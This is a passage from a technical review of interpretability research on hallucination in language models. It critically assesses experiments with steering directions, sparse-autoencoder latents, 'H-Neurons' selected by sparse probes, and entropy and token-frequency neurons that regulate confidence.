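Galeone and colleagues suggest testing whether a direction that steers the model also works as a detector. The format direction did so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This test is more informative than the angle, but researchers can't use it to predict whether steering will work, because it requires a direction that already steers. The evidence for it also comes from only two behaviours. Other geometric measures may be more useful. *Understanding Unreliability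 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared activation differences between individual pairs of examples and found that steering worked better when those differences pointed in similar directions.

### The 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues tried to combine detection with control by rotating the hand-picked detection direction toward the refusal direction:

$$d_{\text{rot}}(\theta) = \cos\theta\; d_{\text{det}} + \sin\theta\; d_{\text{ref}\perp},$$

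where $d_{\text{ref}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to $d_{\text{det}}$, scaled to length one. A rotation of 15° raises the cosine with the refusal direction from 0.12 to about 0.37. They added the rotated direction at a strength of 15 while Gemma answered 115 new questions:

| Questions | Number | Unedited | With rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented | 30 | 40% abstention | 73% abstention |
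| Plausible inventions | 30 | 13% abstention | 60% abstention |
| Real, well known | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Real, obscure | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real, but invented-sounding | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The edit was quite selective, with only one false refusal among the 55 real questions. But the test didn't include the unrotated direction, so it doesn't show that the rotation helped. In an earlier trial on 20 invented entities, abstention was 60% without an edit, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the 15° rotation, so the two directions differed by one question. In a larger test, the unrotated direction had already reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. So at least one near-perfect detector had a useful effect on this behaviour, although the paper describes detection directions as weak controls.

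The method worked less consistently on other models. With its strength adjusted, it raised abstention to 93% on 15 invented entities in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but Gemma 2 9B resisted the edit. Llama 3.2 1B already abstained on every invented entity, and reversing the edit made it fabricate on 80% of them. Llama's detection and refusal directions were also nearly perpendicular, so Galeone and colleagues take its abstentions as evidence that detection and action are separate computations. This inference is weak because Llama abstained on invented entities but answered questions about real ones, so some information about the difference must reach its output. As the researchers acknowledge, that information may travel along a direction they didn't measure.

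All five researchers list a company, Alomana, as their affiliation. This is a weak reason to distrust the measurements, especially since the researchers reported that their own proposed diagnostic failed. The small groups of questions and overlapping word lists are more serious concerns.

### Accuracy and effect along a range of directions

A more careful comparison, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, covers three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. It uses a family of directions

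$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference of means, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma_W$ measures how much activations vary within each class. At small values of $\lambda$, the formula reduces the weight on directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, which usually helps a probe but not necessarily steering. At large values, $w_\lambda$ approaches the difference of means.

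Sadeghi and Becker chose steering strengths so that each direction changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. This addresses a weakness in Marks and Tegmark's comparison, where the difference-of-means edit could be larger. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), the best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference of means. Detection and steering therefore seem to favour different directions, even in tests without invented names or hand-picked tokens. However, steering with the difference of means does not guarantee useful control, as its effect on fabrication in Gemma shows.

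*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov) distinguishes two roles for SAE latents. Input features mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, while output features have an understandable effect on what it writes. A search for latents that are active on unfamiliar names selects for input features. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that is consistently active before invented numbers and dates. Suppressing it didn't stop the inventions, but strongly activating it could make the output more faithful to the supplied documents. The latent seems to be a warning signal that is normally too weak to change the answer, so someone who assumed it caused the errors would have suppressed it when they needed to strengthen it. This evidence comes from a few examples.

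Whether steering fails also depends on how success is measured. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters along directions that distinguish wrong answers from correct ones. No wrong answer became correct at any of the six strengths tested. The test used 500 trivia questions, so there were about 2,400 chances for a correction across the models if every wrong answer was steered. Such a uniform result might mean that the edits barely changed the output. Steering also can't supply facts that a model lacks. It could still make the model abstain, but this measure would count an abstention as a failure.

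Other experiments have found directions that can be used both to detect hallucination and to control it. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), a probe on an observer model detected contextual hallucinations, and manipulating the probe's direction changed how often the generating model hallucinated. In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder found directions associated with fabrication about unknown entities and used them to change models' answers with little disruption. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* trains the effect of such steering into a model's weights, so that the model abstains on questions it can't answer.

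### An ablation that reduced correct answers

An intervention can also pass a comparison with random edits and still make hallucination worse. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for entity latents in Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 13 times the size of Gemma 2 2B. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). A linear probe reached 0.887, but the improvement was not statistically clear. Steering with that latent didn't help the model abstain on the right questions.

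Vicentino then ablated 200 latents, about 0.3% of the SAE's dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations away from those of random sets of the same size, which might have passed as evidence of a mechanism for abstention. But when Claude judged whether the answers about known entities were correct, the results were much worse:

| Answers about known entities | Before ablation | After ablation |
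|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 62% | 77% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 30% | 23% |

If most of the answers in the last row were abstentions, the ablation made the model decline less often on entities it supposedly knew. The model gave more wrong answers and no correct ones, but someone who counted only refusals could mistake the drop in refusals for better calibration, meaning a closer match between when the model answers and when it knows the answer.

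Vicentino concludes that the ablation identified a "hallucination-induction circuit", but the figures don't establish that. The latents may have carried information the model needs to recall facts, in which case removing them would produce false answers even if no such circuit exists. The unedited model was also right about "known" entities only 8% of the time, which is odd. Either the questions were much harder than that label suggests, or the judge was very strict. The practical warning still holds, because the comparison with random sets shows only that the chosen latents matter more than others, not that removing them helps.

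### More abstentions without better calibration

An increase in abstention can be misleading too. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20. An edit that turns half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones into abstentions leaves 20 of each. This halves the number of hallucinations, but the remaining answers are still right only half the time. To improve calibration, the edit would have to remove wrong answers more often than correct ones.

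Sadeghi and Becker examined which errors their steering removed, using 4,000 questions about entities. For each question, they compared the model's main answer with five sampled answers. They called an error uncertain if the same wrong answer appeared in at most two samples, and confident if it appeared in at least four. In both cases, none of the samples was correct. Steering toward "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones, so the confident errors mostly remained. Steering also rarely corrected a wrong answer when one of the samples had been right.

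One remedy is to steer only when a probe flags the question. Sadeghi and Becker required this method to keep at least 80% of the abstentions that steering added on uncertain errors, and no more than half of those it added on questions the model had answered correctly. The method protected correct answers, but it met both requirements only on Qwen. A detector can therefore be useful for deciding when to apply an edit, even if its own direction is a poor control.

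*HACK* (2025) tested steering meant to produce correct answers instead of abstentions. The steering reduced errors when the model had the relevant knowledge, but not when the knowledge was missing. It also lowered factuality by up to 7% on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

### The cost of making a model follow its context

Steering can reduce contextual hallucinations but cause new factual errors. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to follow a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. In one example, the model has learned that Arkansas won the 1994 college basketball championship, but the passage names Duke. The training examples contrasted the passage's answer with the model's original one, and included questions without a passage to preserve ordinary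 recall.

They then tested the models with conflicting passages, with no passage, and with distractors. A distractor was on a related topic but didn't answer the question, such as a sentence about Kentucky's win in 1996. The expected answer was the passage's in the first test and the original answer in the other two. The table gives accuracy before and after steering with a difference of means:

| Model | Conflicting passage | No passage | Distractor |
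|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

All five steering methods tested raised accuracy by 8 to 27 points with conflicting passages but lowered it by 10 to 25 points with distractors. Results without a passage changed little, so testing only that case would have missed this trade-off. One method, which trains the steering vector directly on the desired answers, also cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge benchmark by 27 points.

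The edit seems to make models rely on the text in the prompt whether or not it is relevant. But the distractor scores may exaggerate the harm, because only the original answer counts as correct. A model that replied that the passage didn't contain the answer would be marked wrong, even though this might be a reasonable response.

In these experiments, a linear probe's direction worked about as well as the difference of means. With conflicting passages, their gains never differed by more than 2 points. Unlike Galeone and colleagues' probe, this one had learned to separate two answers to the same question, so its direction was more closely related to the model's output than to its input.

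## Neurons selected because they predict hallucination

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a small set of neurons in each of six models that might produce false answers. Such a set would explain hallucination more specifically than a direction in the residual stream. Fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons were enough to predict many of its errors, and scaling those neurons up or down changed the model's behavior. Later work has confirmed that the neurons predict errors but provides little evidence that they cause factual errors.

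### How the method chooses neurons

Gao and colleagues asked each model the same trivia questions ten times, with some randomness in how it worded its answers. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, never declining to answer. GPT-4o then marked the words that contained the answer, leaving out filler such as "The answer is".

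They next measured how much each MLP neuron contributed at each token. Neuron $j$ has an activation $z_{j,t}$ at token $t$ and writes along a vector $w_j$. Its score, called CETT, is the length of what it writes divided by the length of the whole MLP block's output $m_t$:

$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert m_t\rVert}.$$

For example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.5 scores 0.05 if the block's output has length 20. An activation of −2 gives the same score, so CETT measures the size of a contribution but not its sign.

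Gao and colleagues averaged these scores over the answer words and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the answer words of wrong responses from everything else, by minimizing

$$-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|,$$

where $\theta_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$. The second term is an L1 penalty, which makes most of the weights exactly zero. The H-Neurons are those with positive weights, so their contributions tend to be larger when the answer is wrong. The published proportions imply about 9 H-Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and 35 in Gemma 3 4B.

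The test sets contained equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On trivia, probes on the H-Neurons were right 70 to 84% of the time in models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 56 to 68% for probes on the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, accuracy ranged from 97% in Llama 3.3 70B to 43% in Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing. The probes also predicted errors in the base versions of the models, so the pattern seems to predate chat training. All of these results come from probes that read the answer words themselves, and they show only that the neurons are associated with errors.

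### What scaling the neurons changed

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activation of every H-Neuron by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3. They measured four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise in a question, following a misleading passage, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, and carrying out requests that the model should refuse.

Compliance generally increased with $\alpha$. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, apparently in percentage points per unit of $\alpha$. The increase was not always steady. As $\alpha$ rose, Gemma 3 4B yielded to objections more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong scaling may push activations outside their usual range.

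They call this behaviour over-compliance and argue that hallucination is one form of it, since a model that lacks a fact may answer anyway because the user expects an answer. That is plausible, but the four tests don't measure how often the model gets ordinary factual questions wrong. In one of them, a model fails if it follows a passage that contradicts its training, which is what Goyal and Daumé's steering tried to make a model do. Scaling down the H-Neurons could therefore reduce factual errors but increase contextual ones.

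The training data also didn't isolate compliance. The model complied in both groups, because Gao and colleagues excluded questions it declined to answer. A neuron that represented only an inclination to answer would be about equally active in correct and wrong answers, so the probe would be unlikely to select it.

Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the L1 penalty by maximizing the sum of the probe's detection accuracy and the model's performance on trivia with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons that the model can lose without doing worse on trivia, so good performance after suppression would not be independent evidence that removing them is safe. Their main results also don't compare scaling the H-Neurons with scaling random neurons.

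*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the work of Gao and colleagues as showing that suppression reduces errors in factual question answering. Gao and colleagues make the weaker claim that simple suppression or amplification is not enough for effective control, and that the difficulty is reducing hallucination without making the model less helpful.

### Why a sparse probe can choose arbitrarily

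Even if the H-Neurons affect errors, other neurons might do so equally well. An L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from a group that carries nearly the same information, and small differences in the data can determine which one. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same score $x$, and the probe needs to add $2x$ to its output. It can divide the weight between them in several ways:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) | L2 penalty (sum of squares) |
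|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L2 penalty favours an even split, but the L1 penalty is the same in every row. When A's scores are 1% larger than B's in one sample of answers, a weight of 1.98 on A is enough, so the L1 probe puts all the weight on A and drops B. If B's scores are slightly larger in the next sample, the probe keeps B and drops A. Its predictions hardly change, but B has replaced A on the list of "hallucination neurons".

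If the probe selected A but the model uses only B, suppressing A in a causal test has no effect. Suppressing A also has no effect if either neuron alone is enough, as in the OR circuit described earlier. Whether the probe selects a neuron that the model uses could therefore be partly luck.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, looked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They first confirmed that nine neurons or fewer could detect hallucination. Gemma's AUROC was 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on search queries, and MedGemma's results were slightly lower. However, they counted refusals as incorrect, so some "hallucinated" examples may have been abstentions, which could be easier to detect than false answers.

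Cavus and colleagues then examined 22 neurons that the method had selected in Gemma across the three datasets. For 19 of them, the score correlated above 0.7 or below -0.7 with that of at least one unselected neuron. When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the lists changed considerably. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, so two lists of ten neurons that share six would have an overlap of 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap was 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for search queries.

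An L2 penalty changed the lists even more. At most a quarter of the L1 neurons were among the same number of top-ranked L2 neurons, and for search queries none were. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found similar instability in five other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average overlap was 0.467 when only the random seed used to train the probe changed.

The correlations are weaker evidence than the changing lists. Cavus and colleagues don't report how often a randomly chosen neuron has such a close match. CETT may also create some of the correlations, because all scores in a layer have the same denominator and tend to rise together when the block's output shrinks. Two neurons with matching scores may also write along different vectors, in which case one could replace the other in a probe but not in the model.

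One neuron in layer 16 was selected in Gemma for both trivia and biomedical questions, and in MedGemma for biomedical questions. Such a match would be very unlikely by chance among 348,160 neurons, so the selection isn't completely arbitrary. The match suggests that the method repeatedly finds the same region of activity, though other neurons may carry the signal too.

### Suppression made answers less accurate

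Cavus and colleagues also tested whether changing the neurons affects factual answers. They used 500 questions and five random seeds, and compared the selected neurons with random ones from the same layers:

| Share of answers correct | Unedited | Selected neurons set to zero | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
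| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points in Gemma and 0.9 in MedGemma, and both changes were statistically significant ($p$ < 0.001 and $p$ = 0.026). Cavus and colleagues interpret this as confirming the original claim of causal control. But if these neurons make the model give false answers, we might expect suppressing them to improve accuracy rather than lower it.

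The neurons may instead help the model retrieve facts. If they are most active when a fact is difficult to retrieve, their activity would predict errors even though it makes errors less likely. Suppressing them would then cause more false answers. After Vicentino ablated latents in Qwen, the model gave no correct answers about known entities, which could have a similar explanation.

Alternatively, suppression may have made the models more cautious, as Gao and colleagues' theory predicts. Because refusals count as incorrect, accuracy can fall even if hallucination falls too. For example, if suppression turned 12 correct answers and 30 false ones into refusals on a set of 500 questions, accuracy would fall by 2.4 points, as it did in Gemma, while the hallucination rate would fall by 6 points. Reporting refusals separately would distinguish this explanation from the previous one.

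The edit may also have caused slight general damage. Doubling the neurons lowered accuracy too, and in Gemma, editing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for suppressing the selected ones. In MedGemma, editing random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points in the other direction, twice the effect of suppressing the selected ones. The significance tests compared suppression only with the unedited model, so they don't establish that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models' general abilities suffered.

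Vaddi and Vaddi measured the error rate directly in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 new questions from each of six domains, including trivia, law and computer code. Setting the selected neurons to zero raised the error rate by 0.19 percentage points ($p$ = 0.316), and tripling their activations lowered it by 0.06 points. Scaling random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons still predicted errors within most domains, but much less well across domains. This is the clearest evidence here against the idea that a few H-Neurons control factual error. However, some domains asked the model to classify text or make a moral judgment, so the error rate includes more than hallucination as defined here.

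### A possible exception in made-up citations

Chen and colleagues found some evidence that suppressing selected neurons can reduce factual errors. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a somewhat larger model, to list academic papers from memory and checked the title, authors, year, venue and DOI (a standard identifier) of each. To make the selection more stable, they added a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty and repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data. They kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of the fits, which left 30 to 224 neurons for each part of a citation.

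Suppressing the neurons for titles raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing those for authors raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%, as expected if these neurons contribute to hallucination. But suppressing the neurons for years and venues lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 6.1 points, and suppressing those for DOIs raised it by only 0.6. The average gain across the five parts of a citation was about 1 point. Each condition used only about 100 citations, so the gain for titles is six or seven more correct titles.

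The comparison with random neurons is also hard to interpret. Suppressing random neurons cut title accuracy by 16.4 points, a surprisingly large effect for at most a few hundred neurons out of 1.77 million. Suppressing the selected neurons gave better results than suppressing random ones for four of the five parts ($p$ = 0.062). With only five pairs, the test Chen and colleagues used couldn't have given a $p$-value below 0.031.

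They also found that amplifying the neurons for each part of a citation fourfold lowered that part's accuracy in all five cases. This shows that the neurons can affect citations, but the edit was large. Title accuracy fell to 4.7% and author accuracy fell to zero, which looks more like general disruption than an increase in one kind of error. Without a comparison that amplifies random neurons, we can't tell how much of the damage was specific to the selected ones.

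### Random neurons on medical questions

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested hallucination detection and control in three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B, on about 21,000 medical questions each. They ranked neurons in a single layer by how well they separated correct from wrong answers, using activations from around the start of the answer. Probes on the top-ranked neurons had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Random sets of 500 neurons from the same layer did almost as well, and choosing neurons by rank helped mainly when the probe used fewer than about 50.

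Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across many neurons, but they combined four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron was wrong on 74% of questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but on only 5% of a set of automatically generated research questions. A probe could therefore achieve a good AUROC just by distinguishing between the datasets.

The published error counts allow a rough check. In the table, the "dataset only" column gives the AUROC of a score that assigns every question the error rate of its dataset. The two exam columns give results for detectors trained and tested on one set of exam questions, and the last column gives the average result for detectors trained on one dataset and tested on another.

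| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Dataset only | MedMCQA exams | MedQA exams | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral 7B | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| PMC-LLaMA 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

In PMC-LLaMA, the dataset a question comes from predicts hallucination nearly as well as the neurons do, and the detectors work poorly within either set of exams. Random neurons may do well in this model because a question's format can be predicted from almost any large group of neurons. The evidence for a real error signal is much stronger in Llama, where the probe clearly outperforms prediction from the dataset alone. Llama's detectors also transferred fairly well between the two sets of exams (0.76 and 0.82), but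 those trained on research questions reached only 0.54 to 0.59 on the exams.

Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) provide evidence of redundancy that is less open to this objection in *NeuroActiSep*. They used one set of factual prompts to rank neurons in three general models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained and tested detectors separately on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Random neurons were again competitive with selected ones in larger sets, and selection helped mainly in very small sets. This may explain why random neurons did so badly in Gao and colleagues' comparison, which used very small sets.

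The number of H-Neurons also depends on the penalty the researcher chooses. Vankadaru and colleagues' L1 probe kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons in a single layer. A short list therefore shows that a few neurons are enough for a reasonable prediction, but not that only a few are related to the model's errors.

### Steering on the same medical questions

Vankadaru and colleagues tested control on a held-out fifth of the questions. They edited either the neurons with the highest CETT scores, the main direction in which activations varied, or the difference in mean activations between wrong and correct answers. For comparison, they edited random neurons and unrelated directions.

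Steering the selected neurons had an average effect of 0.012 on the model's output, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096, so any average advantage is probably less than 0.01. After correction for multiple tests, none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for steering the selected neurons.

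This result is weak evidence for some combinations, because several of the held-out sets of generated research questions contained fewer than 50 errors and the tests could have missed a moderate effect. Vankadaru and colleagues consider the result more reliable on datasets with higher error rates. They also note that they mainly edited one layer, and that changing several layers or a whole circuit might work better.

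They argue that the edits weren't too weak, because making them stronger didn't steadily change how often the models answered correctly. But we would also see no steady change if every strength tested were too low. Testing an edit already known to change the models' answers would have helped settle this, as Che and Li's refusal direction did for the entity latents. Counting correct answers could also miss changes in confidence, which some neurons regulate without changing the model's preferred answer.

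## Neurons that change confidence without choosing the answer

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds of neuron in a model's last MLP that regulate its confidence. Entropy neurons make the model's predicted distribution over tokens more or less spread out, and token-frequency neurons move that distribution toward or away from the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text. Researchers identify these neurons by their effect on the output, whereas Gao and colleagues selected H-Neurons because they predict errors.

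Confidence here means the probability that a model gives to the tokens it might write. It is separate from correctness, since a false birth date is still false whether the model gives it a probability of 67% or 87%. It also differs from confidence stated in words, such as "I'm certain". *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes stated confidence from token probability, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) attributes inflated stated confidence to its own compact circuit.

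### Rescaling three logits

Suppose a model has only three tokens with which to begin its answer about Wilson Brown's birth. The softmax function turns their logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The table shows what happens when every logit is half as large.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Halved logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1987" | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
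| "1990" | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
| "Unfortunately" | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The ranking is the same in both cases, because dividing by any positive number preserves it. But the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, rises from 0.44 to 0.83. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. For three tokens, the maximum is 1.10.

### Writing where the output matrix does not read

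A transformer can rescale its logits because it normalizes the residual stream just before the output matrix. The standard method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Llama models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. With either method, a component that makes the stream vector longer shrinks every other component's contribution to the logits.

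For example, suppose the part of the stream that the output matrix reads has length 10 and a neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to it. The total length becomes $\sqrt{100 + 300} = 20$, so the model divides by twice as much. If the output matrix maps the added vector to zero, the only effect is to halve every logit.

Entropy neurons come close to changing a model's confidence without choosing its answer. Stolfo and colleagues broke GPT-2 Small's output matrix into 768 directions, ordered by how strongly the matrix responds to each. The matrix barely responds to roughly the last dozen, and the six entropy neurons they selected write almost exclusively along those, so they have little direct effect on the logits. But these neurons also have unusually large output weights, which training penalizes, so they probably do something useful.

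*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) had already found that fixing such neurons at high activations raises entropy, and that doing the same to another neuron lowers it. But it warned that fixed activations don't show how the model normally uses these neurons. Increasing the activation sometimes even lowered entropy.

### Freezing the normalization scale

Stolfo and colleagues therefore tested the neurons' ordinary variation. They replaced one neuron's activation at a time with its average and measured the change in loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually comes next. They ran this ablation twice, first letting the normalization respond and then holding its divisor at the value it had before the ablation. If $T$ is the average absolute change in loss in the first run and $D$ the change in the second, the share of the effect that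 depends on rescaling is

$$1 - \frac{D}{T}.$$

An ablation that changes the loss by 0.10 with the divisor free and 0.02 with it frozen would have a share of 80%. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, freezing the divisor made no significant difference. For entropy neurons it mattered a lot, though by an amount that varied between models:

| Models | Effect that depends on rescaling | Effect that remains with the divisor frozen |
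|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | About 80% | About 20% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | About 30–40% | About 60–70% |

These shares are not strictly separate contributions, because the two paths can partly cancel, but "entropy neuron" is a less accurate name in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect on loss doesn't depend on a change in the normalization. A neuron that acts directly on the logits can favour one token over another. Stolfo and colleagues, by contrast, found neurons in LLaMA2 7B that changed the entropy substantially but rarely changed the top token.

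Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing normalization from GPT-2, replacing each divisor with a fixed number while training the model a little further. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons then had no effect on loss. The model became overconfident, with its average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its interval as 0.018 to 0.020).

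This supports the proposed mechanism, but the loss of three neurons may explain only part of the overconfidence. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other components also became worse at handling uncertainty. Ordinary further training that kept normalization also weakened the neurons.

### Hedging without detecting errors

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to hedge against confident mistakes. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average, the loss fell slightly where the model's prediction was right but rose sharply where the model was confidently wrong. On one web page, the model expected "Mes" to continue as "otherapy", and the neuron's activity limited the loss from that mistake.

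Any reduction in confidence would produce this pattern, whether or not the neuron detects errors. In the three-token example, halving the logits raises the loss by only 0.26 if "1987" is the right continuation, and lowers it by 1.74 if "Unfortunately" is. A neuron that was equally active on right and wrong predictions would therefore also look like a hedge. These errors are also failures to predict the next word of a web page, which is different from stating something false.

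The neuron's behaviour on repeated text suggests that it responds to something other than error. Stolfo and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one, so that GPT-2 Small could easily predict the second copy. The neuron's activation changed substantially on the second copy, and capping it there reduced entropy by up to 70%. Disabling attention heads that continue repeated sequences brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. The neuron was therefore reducing the model's confidence on text the model mostly predicted correctly.

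### Token-frequency neurons can change the answer

When a language model is unsure, its predictions tend to drift toward how often each token appears in its training text. Token-frequency neurons regulate this drift by adding a multiple of each token's log frequency to its logit. Unlike rescaling, this can change the ranking of the tokens. If "1990" were ten times as common as "1987", its log frequency would be 2.3 higher. Adding each token's log frequency to its logit would then turn the two-point lead of "1987" into a deficit of 0.3.

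Stolfo and colleagues identified these neurons in Pythia 410M with a similar two-step ablation. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average, then restored the logits' original component along the log-frequency direction and measured how much of the change in loss disappeared. For a handful of neurons, much of the change disappeared. One of them lowered confidence by suppressing common tokens, where we'd expect it to promote them. It did so because Pythia predicts common tokens too often, so moving its predictions toward the true frequencies makes those tokens less likely.

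Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that the neurons matter only because they write along one direction, which they found in the output matrices of models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. They split the final state of the stream into a frequency part and everything else,

$$y = \lambda\, d_{\text{prior}} + y_{\text{context}},$$

where the output matrix turns $d_{\text{prior}}$ into approximately the training frequencies. The number $\lambda$ measures how much the model relies on them. It fell as a passage supplied more information and stayed high when the tokens were shuffled.

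Liu and colleagues then multiplied $\lambda$ by a constant while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 1,536 school maths problems, always choosing the most likely token. Reducing $\lambda$ to 65% of its normal value removed 14.3% of the errors, or about 27 of 189. In one problem, the unedited model divided cookies among four friends but left out the host of the party. After "There are 4 friends", the token "invited" had a probability of 16%, but a comma was more likely. With $\lambda$ reduced, "invited" became the most likely token and the model then counted the host.

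So the frequency path can change whether an answer is right. The size of the gain is less certain, because 65% was the best of several settings tried on the same problems. The improvement was statistically significant in only two of nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It is weak evidence that all nine improved at their best setting, because the settings included leaving the model unedited, so the best result couldn't be worse than no change. The errors were also mistakes in reasoning, not false claims about the world. Liu and colleagues propose $\lambda$ as a signal of hallucination but don't test it as one.

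### Copying from a false passage

Entropy neurons can occasionally change an answer too. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) gave five models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model could copy "Italy", recall "France", or write something else. The study replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average, then did the same to 100 random sets of the same size for comparison. Entropy neurons made up less than 0.3% of the last layer's neurons in each model. The table gives the averages for the random sets in brackets.

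| Model | Any change of source | Recalled answer became copied | Other answer became copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying and favour stored knowledge. The claim about copying has some support, since ablating these neurons turned more of the "other" answers into copied ones in four models. The claim about stored knowledge is doubtful. Ablating entropy neurons turned recalled answers into copied ones more often than ablating random neurons did in Phi-1.5 and Mistral, but less often in the other three models.

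The main result, though, is that at least 99% of answers kept the same source in every model. In Llama 3 8B, one edit that pushed the neurons to extreme values changed the source of 99.5% of answers, but this shows only that such edits can control the source.

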